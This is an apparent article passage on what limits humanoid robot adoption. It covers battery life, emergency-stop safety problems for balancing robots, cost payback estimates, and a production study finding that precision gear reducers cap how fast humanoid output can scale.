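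Batteries and safety rules limit even a perfectly trained robot. Brooks says humanoids run for only minutes and can't recharge themselves. Industrial safety standards require a stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The danger rises steeply with weight, so many companies are building lighter humanoids, which are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed. Engineers may find a fix, as Rethink did with a circuit that braked its robots' arms when the power went off.

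The cost of the robot is probably a smaller obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for eight hours a day would take about eight months, not counting repairs and the wages of anyone who helps it. Either robot would be a good investment if it lasted a few years.

Factories would then limit how quickly robots spread. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current output would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Tesla designed its first Optimus line to make a million a year, and dexterous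 hands like Optimus's could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière conclude that makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if gear production expanded quickly.

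Those numbers rule out one forecast regardless of how much data robots need. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. That is about 13 million robots, which would take 26 years to build at the rate today's supply of reducers allows.
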